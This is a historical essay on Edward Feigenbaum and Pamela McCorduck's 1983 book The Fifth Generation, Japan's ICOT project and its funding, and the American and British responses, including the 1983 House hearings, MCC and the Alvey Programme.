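# Edward Feigenbaum's case for AI as a national race and its influence on policy in the 1980s

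## Japan's Fifth Generation project and American fears about computing

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), described a Japanese national programme to build computers that reason with stored knowledge. They argued that success would give Japan economic and strategic leadership, and that the United States needed its own national plan. Feigenbaum made the same case to Congress in June 1983. The book is an early and full example of the race framing of AI, which presents the technology as a contest between nations in which the first to succeed gains a lasting lead.

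Accounts of the period often tie three research programmes to the Japanese challenge: MCC, a consortium of US companies in Austin, Texas; the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency; and Britain's Alvey Programme. It is hard to establish how much Feigenbaum's book influenced any of them, because Americans had worried about Japanese electronics for years before it came out, and Japan had announced its plans internationally itself.

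### Feigenbaum and expert systems

Feigenbaum took his doctorate in 1960 at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, under Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and joined Stanford in 1965. He made his name with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to problems in a narrow field. Dendral, the best known of the early ones, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, another Stanford program, diagnosed blood infections. A rule of the kind MYCIN used runs roughly like this:

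> If the bacterium is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides*.

An expert system holds hundreds of these rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compares their conditions with the facts of the case and draws the conclusions that follow. One rule's conclusion can then meet a condition of the next, so identifying the bacterium can lead to a choice of drug. Because the engine itself contains no medical knowledge, it could in principle give advice about oil wells or tax with a different set of rules.

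Feigenbaum later recommended a large national investment in his own specialty. DARPA, then the main funder of American AI research and the agency behind one of the three programmes, had supported his work at Stanford. He also had a commercial stake as a co-founder of two expert-system companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, which opened in July 1981. These interests are relevant to his advocacy, though they do not make his argument wrong.

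### What Japan announced

The Japanese plan came out of a long committee process. In 1979 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a study of what computers should follow the fourth generation, which was then current. Earlier generations had taken their names from their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. According to Koichi Furukawa, a Japanese computer scientist who took part in the project, the committee and its subcommittee held well over a hundred meetings before the end of 1981 (quoted in Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). MITI presented the outcome to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981.

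The committee's reasons were partly economic and partly a matter of national standing. In the summary published by JIPDEC (1982), the computing centre that ran the study for MITI, the committee pointed out that Japan had little land, could not feed itself and depended on imported energy. But Japan had an educated workforce, so the committee argued that it should treat information as a resource comparable to food and energy. Better computers would raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, where factory automation had changed little, and help with the costs of an ageing population. The committee also thought Japan no longer needed to chase more developed countries and should start to lead.

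The committee's text can be read as a bid for dominance, but it also supports other readings. It lists "bargaining power" among the project's benefits, and in the same passage describes the investment as a duty Japan owed the world as an economic power. In Kahaner's report, Furukawa describes a shift from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to science, and MITI invited overseas institutes to take part. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) states more plainly that MITI wanted to boost Japan's computer industry. An American looking for a threat could find one in the official wording, but only by overlooking a good deal about cooperation.

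The committee wanted machines that could take in speech, pictures and everyday language, draw on stored knowledge, learn, and write some of their own programs.

The Fifth Generation project was based partly on logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules instead of spelling out each step. The machine then looks for a chain of facts and rules that proves an answer. Given that Anna is Ben's parent, that Ben is Clara's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Anna is Clara's grandparent. Prolog, a language first completed in 1972, works this way, and the project adopted it as its starting point. Logic programs closely resemble expert systems, since both use if-then rules and an engine that connects them.

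The other idea was parallel hardware. Conventional computers carried out one instruction after another. The committee proposed a prototype with about a thousand processors working at once, each following part of the reasoning. It aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is a single step from rule to conclusion. Typical workstations of the time performed about 100,000, so the plan called for a machine 1,000 to 10,000 times faster within ten years. The schedule allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype.

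*Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, places the Fifth Generation project alongside other MITI national projects in supercomputing and robotics. Supercomputers do very fast numerical calculation, and rivalry over them was separate from rivalry over AI. The press confused the supercomputing and Fifth Generation projects, as David Ahl of the magazine *Creative Computing* remarked after interviewing the Fifth Generation's director. An American official who worried about "Japanese computers" in 1982 may have had either in mind.

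### The institute and its money

MITI and eight companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. It opened in Tokyo on 14 April 1982. The companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Nippon Electric, Mitsubishi, Matsushita, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba. They lent researchers to ICOT, as did MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory and the national telephone company. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, was in his mid-forties and insisted that everyone else be under thirty-five.

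Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited the project in August 1982. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine extract from their book, describes forty researchers at long tables in one sunny room on the twenty-first floor. The only computers visible were a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and some terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. They thought most American graduate students would have looked down on these facilities.

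They put the government's planned spending at about $450 million over ten years, as seed money that industry would match or perhaps double. Laws (1984), in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, summarises a *New York Times* report in which Fuchi said it would have been difficult to spend 100 billion yen. That was about $435 million at roughly 230 yen to the dollar, so the book's figure fairly reflected the original ambition. But Furukawa's stage-by-stage spending figures, which Kahaner reproduces, add up to only about 54 billion yen over eleven years, a little more than half of the 100 billion.

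This shortfall is hard to see in dollar totals. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) converts 54.15 billion yen to $416.54 million, close to the book's $450 million, but it uses a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1984 rate, the same yen were worth about $235 million, so most of the apparent agreement comes from the yen's rise.

The money also arrived slowly. Ahl (1984) reports in *Progress on the project* that the first-year allocation was 470 million yen, about $2 million, rising to 2.7 billion yen in 1983 and 5.1 billion in 1984. MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance, and under the plan in ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, later funding depended on earlier results. The $450 million was an intention that no Japanese government had committed itself to.

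By April 1984 the eight firms had supplied 35 of ICOT's 42 researchers and part-time help from about a hundred more people, but none of industry's matching money. Several had at first thought the scheme too idealistic. In the report that Laws summarised, a Fujitsu official explained the reluctance by saying that the project would produce technology for the 1990s and the company needed products before then.

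For comparison, IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982, more than three times what the Japanese government planned to spend on the project over the whole decade. Yet the Los Angeles Times (1989) still described it as a multibillion-dollar effort on the scale of the American moon landing. Americans were therefore reacting partly to the project's plans and partly to its reputation, which made the institute seem much larger than it was.

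### American alarm before the book

That reputation drew on what Japanese firms had already done in other industries, most visibly cars. Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest car maker in 1980, soon after Chrysler had asked the US government for loan guarantees. In 1981, under American pressure, the Japanese government agreed to limit car exports.

In computing, American concern centered on memory chips. Multinational Monitor (1984) traced the problem to the recession of 1974–75, when American chip makers slowed their investment and Japanese firms kept building. When demand picked up later in the decade, the American companies could not meet it, and Japanese suppliers filled the gap. By 1980 Japanese firms held about 42 per cent of the market for the 16K memory chip, which the industry treated as a bellwether.

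That figure comes from the House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Trade's *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy* (1980), which is also the best guide to how far the alarm had spread. Julian Gresser, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, wrote the report and began with a February 1978 *Fortune* article about Japanese spies in Silicon Valley. Congress held hearings in 1978 and 1979 on semiconductors, computers and trade with Japan. A House task force, the Commerce Department, the Comptroller General, the International Trade Commission and others then issued reports warning that American chip, computer and telecommunications firms would soon face intense foreign competition, above all from Japan.

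The State Department commissioned Gresser's study in January 1979. To prepare it, he brought together a group that grew to about forty people, including key staff from the major federal agencies and about eight congressional committees and subcommittees. Staff like these draft policy, and they were discussing Japan's computer industry more than two years before MITI's conference.

Much of what Gresser wrote could have appeared in *The Fifth Generation*. He argued that the computer had become central to Japan's economic security and would shape the industries of the 1980s, and that these industries would soon make Japan pre-eminent in the world economy. He suggested that foreign firms or governments might one day deny the United States the most advanced technology for military use. He also called for federal research contracts and an Industrial Policy Council.

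The study is limited as evidence. The committee printed it for information and did not endorse it, and members of Gresser's group disagreed about whether the United States should have an industrial policy at all. Gresser saw no sign of an imminent foreign takeover, and his summary does not mention artificial intelligence. By 1980, therefore, people in Washington were discussing the idea that a national plan for computers might decide economic leadership. The Tokyo conference added the claim that the decisive computers would be intelligent.

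Worry about Japanese competition had begun to influence American spending on chip research before the book appeared. The Pentagon started its Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme (VHSIC) in 1979 to get faster chips into weapons. Japanese competition was part of the background, but the military was chiefly concerned about its technical lead over the Soviet Union, so the programme is weaker evidence of fear of Japan than the Semiconductor Research Corporation. American chip and computer companies founded the corporation in 1982 to pool money for university research, and competition from Japan was a main reason.

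### Four possible causes

When an official of the 1980s says that a programme was a response to "the Japanese", the phrase can cover at least four different things:

- General fear of Japanese industry, which was strong in Washington by 1978. The signs of it are complaints about chips, cars, trade barriers or antitrust law, and they need not involve AI.
- Japan's announcement of October 1981. A planning paper that cites the Fifth Generation project or ICOT points here, as does an official who came home from the Tokyo conference with a proposal.
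- Feigenbaum's personal advocacy. He could talk to officials and colleagues before he published anything, so this influence could be older than the book. Showing it takes a letter, a meeting or someone's memory of being persuaded.
- The book. It cannot have caused a decision that somebody took before 1983, unless a draft reached them first, and that would need its own proof.

Evidence that Japan's announcement of the project influenced American policy is not evidence that the book *The Fifth Generation* did, though writers easily confuse the two. Körner and colleagues credit the Fifth Generation project with giving rise to MCC. If they are right, that supports the influence of the announcement but not of the book. Warren's *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982) discussed the project and the reactions to it in *AI Magazine* a year before the book appeared. An American research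 manager who read that article could have asked for a bigger budget in response to Japan without any influence from the book.

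## What Feigenbaum argued in the book and before Congress

*The Fifth Generation* was out by early summer 1983. The columnist David Thornburg called it a recently published book in the July issue of the home-computing magazine *Compute!*, and newspapers reviewed it in August. The exact month of publication is uncertain, so members of Congress may or may not have been able to read it before Feigenbaum testified at the end of June.

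Feigenbaum and McCorduck published a revised edition within the year. Roland (2002) notes in *Strategic Computing* that they singled out DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative there as a particularly appropriate response to Japan. DARPA had already proposed the programme, so the revised edition cannot have prompted it.

The argument of the book has five steps:

1. Knowledge is replacing land, labour and capital as the main source of national wealth.
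2. AI will turn knowledge into a product that a country can manufacture and sell.
3. The country that does this first will turn a small lead into a decisive one.
4. Japan has a plan for doing it, and the United States has none.
5. The United States therefore needs a national effort of its own, and soon.

### Knowledge as wealth and as a product

In the magazine version of their book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck started from Adam Smith and argued that the wealth of nations, which had once depended on land, labour and capital, would in future depend on "information, knowledge, and intelligence". They took much of this from the Harvard sociologist Daniel Bell, who had predicted a postindustrial society organised around theoretical knowledge. They supported the argument with employment figures. Feeding Americans took nearly 40 per cent of the workforce in 1900 and only 3 per cent by the early 1980s,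 and labour economists expected factory work to fall from 25 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent in less than fifty years. They saw resource wealth as a poor alternative, since many oil exporters had ended up with inflation and stalled industry, while Japan had grown rich with almost no natural resources.

The figures show people moving out of farms and factories, but the claim that owning the best reasoning software would make a country rich needed a separate argument.

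Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared AI in the early 1980s to the car in 1890. The machines worked, but craftsmen built them one at a time and only enthusiasts could put up with them. Japan, they wrote, meant to do for AI what Henry Ford had done for the car. It would get rid of the difficult programming languages and the struggle to put human knowledge into machine form, then sell the result to everybody. They predicted that professionals and clerks would become many times more productive, and that Japanese manufactured goods would improve because more knowledge would go into designing them.

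Speed was central to the argument. People walk at about four miles an hour and drive at about forty, and that tenfold increase had changed how everyone lived. For computing, Thornburg wrote that an Apple II might manage about 100 logical inferences per second, a ten-millionth of the project's top target.

A faster machine still needs something to reason with. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a colleague of Feigenbaum's at Stanford, made a similar point in a review that *Reason* magazine published in April 1984. He thought that parallel machines for logic programming were straightforward engineering and would probably get built, but that common-sense reasoning was much harder because it needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on it, he was told that no one was. He also doubted that engineers on three-year loan from computer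 companies were the right people for it.

McCarthy studied common sense himself, so he was hardly neutral about its importance. But his objection shows the weakness of the comparison with cars. Ford knew what a car was and had to make it cheaply, whereas the Japanese plan, as McCarthy pointed out, was vague about both the level of intelligence and the applications.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was harsher in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He reminded readers that Herbert Simon, Feigenbaum's old supervisor, and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, and had expected them to handle the whole range of human problems within the "visible future". Weizenbaum still found this ambition absurd. He expected Japan to produce remarkable hardware over the next decade, but nothing radically ahead of American designs.

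Weizenbaum also accused Feigenbaum and McCorduck of misreporting the views of the computer pioneer John von Neumann and of not naming their critics. In the exchange of letters that December, the two mostly made jokes and answered neither charge. They did correct him on one point, saying that Feigenbaum was not the principal author and that his name came first only because of alphabetical order.

### Why a small lead was supposed to become decisive

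The case for a race depends more on what happens once somebody has intelligent machines than on whether such machines are possible. Feigenbaum and McCorduck claimed that the new technology would make a small advantage "big, powerful, and eventually decisive". They argued that more productive workers and better-designed products would win export markets. Computing was also moving so fast, with prices halving and power doubling about every two years, that a country that waited would soon be far behind. And whoever controlled the key machines would have leverage over other industries. On this last point they quoted the Japanese committee's remark about bargaining power, and they concluded that the whole project was "an exquisite piece of economic strategy".

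The military case was shorter, taking up a chapter of only six pages according to Weizenbaum, who quotes a good deal of it. The authors counted 79 Syrian aircraft shot down and no Israeli losses in the two countries' recent air battles. They credited this largely to people using electronics to manage the battle, a job they expected computers to take over. They argued that precise weapons would also save money, since the military would need fewer of them, and that the United States could not lose the technology to Japan, which they thought was casual about technological secrets.

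Weizenbaum complained that the authors promised other compelling reasons for an American project and then gave only one, defence. This is unfair to the argument as a whole, which is mostly about trade and productivity. In the passage he objected to, an unnamed Pentagon official offers to fund an American Fifth Generation project if someone can think of a good defence application. If the quotation is accurate, at least one person in the Pentagon was open to the idea before the book came out.

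The authors' examples fit badly with the idea of a decisive lead. Their history of the car runs from the first Benz motor wagon to the Honda Civic, so the country that started first did not keep its advantage. They also estimated that the United States was two to three years ahead of Japan in the necessary technology. If small leads grew by themselves, Americans had little to worry about. The authors' answer, quoted in *The great race*, an August 1983 review in The Christian Science Monitor, was that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day." That is a fair reply, but it implies that sustained investment is what matters, and a country that has fallen behind can invest too.

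Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe set out a more careful test in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021). A technology is strategic if it is very important, if firms left to themselves will neglect the national interest in it, and if one country's gain comes partly at another's expense. A technology can meet this test because early leaders are hard to dislodge, because it raises productivity across the economy, or because a foreign supplier could cut a country off.

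Feigenbaum and McCorduck used all these ideas without separating them. Their productivity argument is the most convincing, but it supports a race only if the gains stay at home, and ideas in this field crossed borders easily. McCarthy noted that the Fifth Generation project took logic programming from researchers in Marseille and London, and that its researchers also wanted to use "dataflow" methods from MIT, in which each step of a computation runs as soon as its data are ready. Dependence on a foreign supplier was a real worry with memory chips, but it was harder to argue the same about reasoning machines that nobody had yet built.

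McCarthy also rejected talk of a battle to the death that only one computer industry could survive. He was describing Western computer scientists in general, who he thought were using Japan to spur on their colleagues and governments, and he did not attribute the phrase to the book. The book's tone varies. Weizenbaum quotes a warning about the "wimpish end" of the American century, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck also said they had resisted calling the situation a crisis, and they invited Americans to join the Japanese and others in an exhilarating adventure.

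### The plan that America lacked

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that Britain and France were already drawing up their own plans, while the United States, which had pioneered the technology, remained in "disarrayed and diffuse indecision". They believed that only a few industrialists and officials understood what was at stake.

The United States had no single ten-year programme for reasoning machines, but by Weizenbaum's figure, DARPA had spent about $500 million on computer research over the years. That was somewhat more than the Japanese government intended to spend on its entire project. The book praised DARPA for this, so its complaint was about a lack of coordination rather than a lack of money.

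The Christian Science Monitor lists the five options they offered:

- do nothing and muddle through
- create industrial consortia
- form a joint venture with the Japanese
- concentrate on software, where the United States was strong
- set up a national laboratory for knowledge technology

They strongly favoured the national laboratory. This makes it harder to trace later programmes to the book, because neither MCC nor the Strategic Computing Initiative was a national laboratory. MCC matches the consortium option, which the authors had listed but did not prefer.

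Reviewers disagreed about how large an effort Feigenbaum and McCorduck had in mind. Weizenbaum thought they wanted something on the scale of the Moon landing. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a newspaper review of May 1984, likewise described a centrally planned drive as big as the space programme. McCarthy thought they were properly cautious about the kind of project they called for. He said the Apollo model would fail in AI because nobody could tell which research would turn out to matter, whereas Apollo's planners could see all the way to the end and so could cut whatever lay outside the plan.

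McCarthy also worried about who would write the plan. The group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted, and government had a poor record of picking winners. In 1960, for example, it had refused to support the approach that later became the basis of integrated circuits. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and have funders choose among them. That would have suited a scientist like McCarthy, just as a national programme in knowledge technology would have suited Feigenbaum. McCarthy did not object to organised research as such, and he welcomed MCC because industry would pay for some of the basic work.

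### The hearings of June 1983

Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science and Technology held hearings on 29 and 30 June 1983. The printed record, *Japanese technological advances and possible United States responses using research joint ventures* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1984), is 476 pages long, and Feigenbaum's part takes up 28 of them. As the title suggests, the members were chiefly interested in joint research by companies rather than in the national laboratory Feigenbaum preferred. The House issued a further report under the same title in 1984.

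According to Roland, Feigenbaum told members of Congress that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable and called it "the manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the institutions that could answer the Japanese challenge, and compared it to MITI. The comparison was a stretch, since MITI was responsible for Japanese industry and trade as a whole, while DARPA funded research for the military.

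How the members responded is much less clear. Roland writes that Feigenbaum infected them with his alarm and that Congress embraced him as a seer, but the evidence is weaker than these claims suggest. Roland's main example is Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, who complained about the Japanese threat to computing in April, two months before Feigenbaum testified. Battista reasoned from what had happened to American chips and cars, so he could have reached his view without Feigenbaum.

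Physics Today has a slightly better example. Don Fuqua, chair of the full Science and Technology Committee, declared that November that Japan was "threatening our entire computer industry", but he was opening hearings on supercomputers. The magazine described Feigenbaum's warning as being about supercomputers too, the same mix-up that Ahl had noticed in the press.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, also testified to the House that month, but the June testimony that Roland cites comes from a different hearing, held on 14 and 15 June, about computers in energy research. There is no good evidence that Cooper and Feigenbaum shared a panel. Roland's account of how DARPA won over Congress cites no other testimony by Feigenbaum, so the case for Feigenbaum's personal influence on legislators depends heavily on one appearance.

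Roland reports that the computer community derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but the book quotes Gordon Bell, the architect of a very successful American minicomputer, as also alarmed by the Japanese scheme.

### What the project had achieved by 1992

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote in the book that even partial success would "vault" Japan into a distant lead in the world's information business, and that its advantage might be unequivocal by the mid-1990s. According to Steven Schlossstein's review for the Dallas Morning News, they also argued that the spin-offs for telecommunications, robotics and defence would be enormous even if the project failed.

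Japan achieved roughly a partial success. The original announcement referred to several hundred top scientists, but Ishikawa ultimately counted around 100 young engineers. They built working sequential and parallel machines for logic programs. Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe of MIT later assessed the results in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). Boston Global Forum's summary of that evaluation, *Edward Feigenbaum and Japan's Fifth Generation AI Vision* (2025), puts the top speed at 150 million logical inferences per second. This is near the bottom of the committee's target range and about 1,500 times the 100,000 that Thornburg gave in 1983 as the limit for the big computers of the day. The summary also lists two failings: few real-world applications and a programming style outside the mainstream.

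McCarthy's forecast was more accurate than the book's. The parallel hardware that he had called straightforward worked, and the general move to machines that process knowledge, which he had doubted, did not happen on schedule. Japan also did not come to lead the world's information business. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said that even partial success would be enough, which weakens the defense that only the choice of logic programming was wrong and the rest of their theory was sound.

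Other parts of their case held up better. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the plan itself the most valuable result, because it gathered the best ideas from Japan and abroad and gave Japanese industry an agreed view of the future. Expert systems also found users. Feigenbaum chaired a panel that visited 19 Japanese sites for *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (1993), and he later told an American scientific meeting that there seemed to be few barriers to the technology there. Companies "just do it", he said (Stanford University News Service, 1994). He was judging his own specialty, but this is at least some support for the idea that businesses would buy packaged expertise, even without a national victory in a computing race.

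Colin Garvey argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (2019) that Western observers misread the project as an economic threat. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had seen the evidence for a more benign interpretation, since they quoted Japanese hopes for automatic translation and understanding between cultures, but they still treated the project as a bid for markets. MITI did have commercial aims, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck seem to have been wrong more about the size of the threat than about the motive.

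## What the order of events shows: MCC and the Alvey Programme

When *The Fifth Generation* came out in early summer 1983, American companies had already founded MCC and the British government had already approved the Alvey Programme.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1981 | British researchers press for a national AI programme |
| October 1981 | MITI presents the Fifth Generation project in Tokyo, with a British mission in the audience |
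| January 1982 | A workshop at Abingdon proposes a £250 million British programme |
| Early 1982 | William Norris gathers industry leaders in Orlando to plan what becomes MCC |
| April 1982 | The Alvey committee first meets |
| September 1982 | The Alvey committee submits its report |
| January 1983 | Bobby Inman agrees to run MCC |
| 28 April 1983 | The British government approves the Alvey Programme |
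| May 1983 | MCC chooses Austin |
| Early summer 1983 | *The Fifth Generation* comes out in the United States |
| September 1983 | MCC opens |

MCC preceded the book by more than a year. The British approval preceded it by only a month or two, so an advance copy could in theory have reached London in time, but ministers were by then deciding on a report they had held since September. McCarthy drew on notes dated 27 June 1983 for his draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), so Feigenbaum's colleagues were probably reading the book only around the time of the congressional hearings. The newspaper review *Computers that think in Japanese?* dates the British edition, published by Michael Joseph, to 1984. That edition carried an endorsement from the electronics entrepreneur Clive Sinclair, who called the book essential reading for anyone concerned with computers in Britain.

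### How American companies founded MCC

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, was alarmed as soon as he heard of the Japanese plan. Roland quotes his recollection that he "got on the horn and started screaming". He wrote to the presidents of computer companies and went to see the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. He feared that Japan would take American advances in chips, computer design and AI and get them to market first. He was telling the people who ran the industry this well before Feigenbaum and McCorduck made a similar argument in their book.

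Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, brought eighteen industry leaders together in Orlando, Florida. Roland describes the meeting as partly a response to Dertouzos. Norris had commercial reasons too. Multinational Monitor reported that in January 1983 he attributed the need to cooperate mainly to "the Japanese threat" and warned of irreparable losses in markets at home and abroad, which an executive worried about memory chips could also have said in 1980.

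The Fifth Generation project seems to have mattered most as a recruiting argument. Texas Monthly's 1990s article *Is MCC Obsolete?* describes Norris winning over his partners by reminding them of the Japanese plan. The companies were competitors and very reluctant to share information, and in the magazine's view only a threat of this size could bring them together. The article was written after the Japanese project had become famous, but its account fits the date of the Orlando meeting, a few months after the Tokyo conference.

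MCC was founded in 1982, though sources disagree about the date. The IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, a summary of the history of MCC by David Gibson and Everett Rogers, gives 1982 as the year the companies joined forces, and a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory archive record, *Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC)* (1982), describes a visit to the laboratory by MCC members that year. Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* gives 1983, which fits the start of work, since MCC had no employees until then.

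MCC's first employee was Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency and been deputy head of the CIA. Inman gave the dates of his recruitment in an interview with Bachik (1986), *Interview with Admiral Bobby Ray Inman*. The founders telephoned him on 4 October 1982 about a company that competing firms were forming to do very long-range research. He first heard their case a week later and accepted the job on 21 January 1983.

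Inman recalled that 57 places in 27 states bid to house the new company. It chose Austin on 17 or 18 May, according to newspaper headlines in the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*. Texas had offered twenty acres, a $22 million building at a rent of $1 a year, subsidised mortgages for staff and the use of company jets for recruiting. The Texans who put the offer together wanted new industry in case the oil boom ended, so their motive was local as much as national.

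### Members, money and results

Each member bought a share in MCC and then paid extra for the research programmes it wanted. Roland puts the entry fee at $150,000, rising later to $1 million, while Texas Monthly reports that it started at $500,000. The four programmes covered computer-aided design and manufacture, computer architecture, software, and the packaging that protects chips and connects them to one another. MCC owned the patents, and for three years it licensed each one only to the companies that had paid for the programme that produced it, so a firm could share the cost of research without giving the results to every other member.

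This was a broad agenda for the computer industry. It overlapped with the Japanese plan in architecture and software, but its work on chip packaging had little to do with reasoning machines.

Sources disagree on the number of founders. Texas Monthly counts ten, and Bivens (1985) counted twelve in the Philadelphia Inquirer. Multinational Monitor listed thirteen members in January 1984, among them Motorola, Honeywell and Digital Equipment, with combined electronics sales of about $32 billion a year. Roland gives nineteen at the opening in September 1983, which is hard to reconcile with that list and probably includes companies that joined later. MCC planned to spend $50 million to $100 million a year, but Roland's total of $300 million over eight years averages less than $40 million a year.

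IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC. The writer Harvey Newquist, whom Roland cites, thought that recent Justice Department scrutiny had made both companies nervous about working with competitors. IBM probably also had less need to pool money, because its own research budget was far larger than MCC's.

MCC's founders had meant to staff it much as the Japanese staffed ICOT, with researchers on loan who would take new ideas back to their employers. The member companies would not lend their best people, so Inman hired about 90 per cent of the researchers from outside. That raised the quality of the staff but left nobody inside the member companies with a stake in using the work, and reports from Austin went unread.

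The hardware group did best, improving ways to package several chips together and to attach chips to flexible plastic. The software work was less successful. From 1985 to 1988 MCC wrote 70 per cent of its computer-aided design programs in LISP, a language popular in AI research, but no member company adopted it. A vice-president of Honeywell, a founding member, complained that the company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it.

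By 1992, MCC was putting more weight on short-term projects, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992). MCC began entirely on private money, but government later supplied almost 40 per cent of its budget. It stopped work in 2000.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times the actual loss. Companies that planned research together therefore risked a lawsuit from a rival, which might accuse them of agreeing to hold back a product or of shutting others out of a new technology.

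The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced that risk. It required courts to weigh a joint venture's real effects on competition instead of condemning it automatically. It also limited plaintiffs to their actual losses, plus interest and costs, if the partners had notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of the venture. Roland's statement that Congress cut liability by two-thirds is therefore correct for ventures that gave notice, although he describes the one law as two. More than 173 consortia had registered by 1991.

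MCC had been open for about a year when the Act became law in October 1984, so its founders had gone ahead without this antitrust protection. This contradicts Texas Monthly's claim that Congress had to rewrite the antitrust laws to accommodate MCC's founding.

The case that Feigenbaum influenced the Act is weak, although he had testified at the House hearings on joint research. He favoured a national laboratory, which needed public money and would have gained little from a change in antitrust law. The Act applies to joint research in any industry and mentions neither Japan nor AI. Companies that wanted to work together already had a practical reason to ask for the Act, and they could show Congress MCC as a working example.

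### Britain's response to Tokyo

In Britain the plans began with a quarrel over research money. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, drew on interviews with sixty-one people and traced the Alvey Programme to both Tokyo and Swindon, the home of the Science and Engineering Research Council. In September 1981 the council's engineering board planned to cut microelectronics research by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided that the best defence was to propose a large national programme that would need more money.

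They already had a model in ESPRIT, a European programme of joint research in information technology that the European Commission had conceived in 1979. GEC, Plessey and ICL were taking part from Britain. During 1981 Donald Michie of Edinburgh and Robert Kowalski of Imperial College, a founder of logic programming, lobbied for a programme in "intelligent knowledge based systems", a British name for AI. They met members of the research council's committees to discuss it in August, two months before the Tokyo conference.

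The Department of Industry sent six people to Tokyo that October: three professors, two officials and a banking researcher. They came home convinced that the Japanese were serious about an entirely new kind of computing. MITI had presented the project as academic research for the good of mankind, but according to Keliher the rest of the computing world saw an attempt to give Japanese industry the lead. Some also thought Japan had invited foreign academics in order to exploit their ideas. British planners thus came to see much of the situation as a race on their own, more than a year before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published that view.

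Clarke chaired a four-day workshop in Abingdon in January 1982, and the whole Tokyo team took part. The workshop proposed spending £250 million over five years, all of it focused on knowledge-based systems. An effort to defend a research budget had become the national response to Japan. At the end of the month the team reported to industry at a London hotel, where Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, told the company heads that he knew of no earlier meeting quite like it. The company heads asked for a committee of inquiry, and several suggested John Alvey of British Telecom as its chairman. Many knew him from his years buying equipment for the Ministry of Defence.

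The committee's members came mostly from large companies and government bodies, and its one university professor joined only after the first meeting. Its report raised the budget to about £350 million but moved the emphasis away from AI. Knowledge-based systems received £26 million, about 7 per cent, compared with £90 million for advanced chips and £70 million for software engineering. The industrialist who prepared the chip section told Keliher that he had refused to start from scratch and had used the draft written for ESPRIT, so a large part of Britain's response to Japan was European work that predated the Japanese announcement.

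These origins make it too simple to treat the programme as a reply to the Fifth Generation project, although the people in charge described it that way. Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, presented his committee as the government's response to the Japanese programme. Ostler (1990), in *The Alvey Programme*, however, concluded from the history by Brian Oakley, who directed the programme, and the journalist Kenneth Owen that the British effort was more than a panic reaction to Japan's project.

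The evidence suggests that Japan's announcement made a large programme politically possible. Clarke and Thomas were already looking for one, but the research council had told its committee that extra money would require a national initiative. The announcement gave them a reason that ministers and company chairmen could accept.

### What the British government approved

Margaret Thatcher's government disliked industrial subsidies and took seven months to decide. Officials complained to Keliher that the report did not state its objectives clearly. The Treasury applied what one source called the "Red Jelly Test", replacing the name of the technology with "red jelly" to see whether the argument for a subsidy read just as well. If it did, the department had not shown why that technology deserved the money. As late as 14 February 1983, Baker told the Commons that ministers were still considering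 their response (Hansard, 1983).

The hardest argument was over how much companies should pay. The committee wanted the government to meet 90 per cent of the cost of projects whose results many firms would share, and half the cost of other industrial work. Ministers thought a company paying only a tenth would not take enough care over the results. By one official's account, the Treasury was prepared to accept a government share of 60 per cent overall, but Thatcher answered "fifty or nothing". Opposition peers warned in the Lords debate that 50 per cent might be too little to bring in small firms, and Keliher concluded that this rate did keep most of them out.

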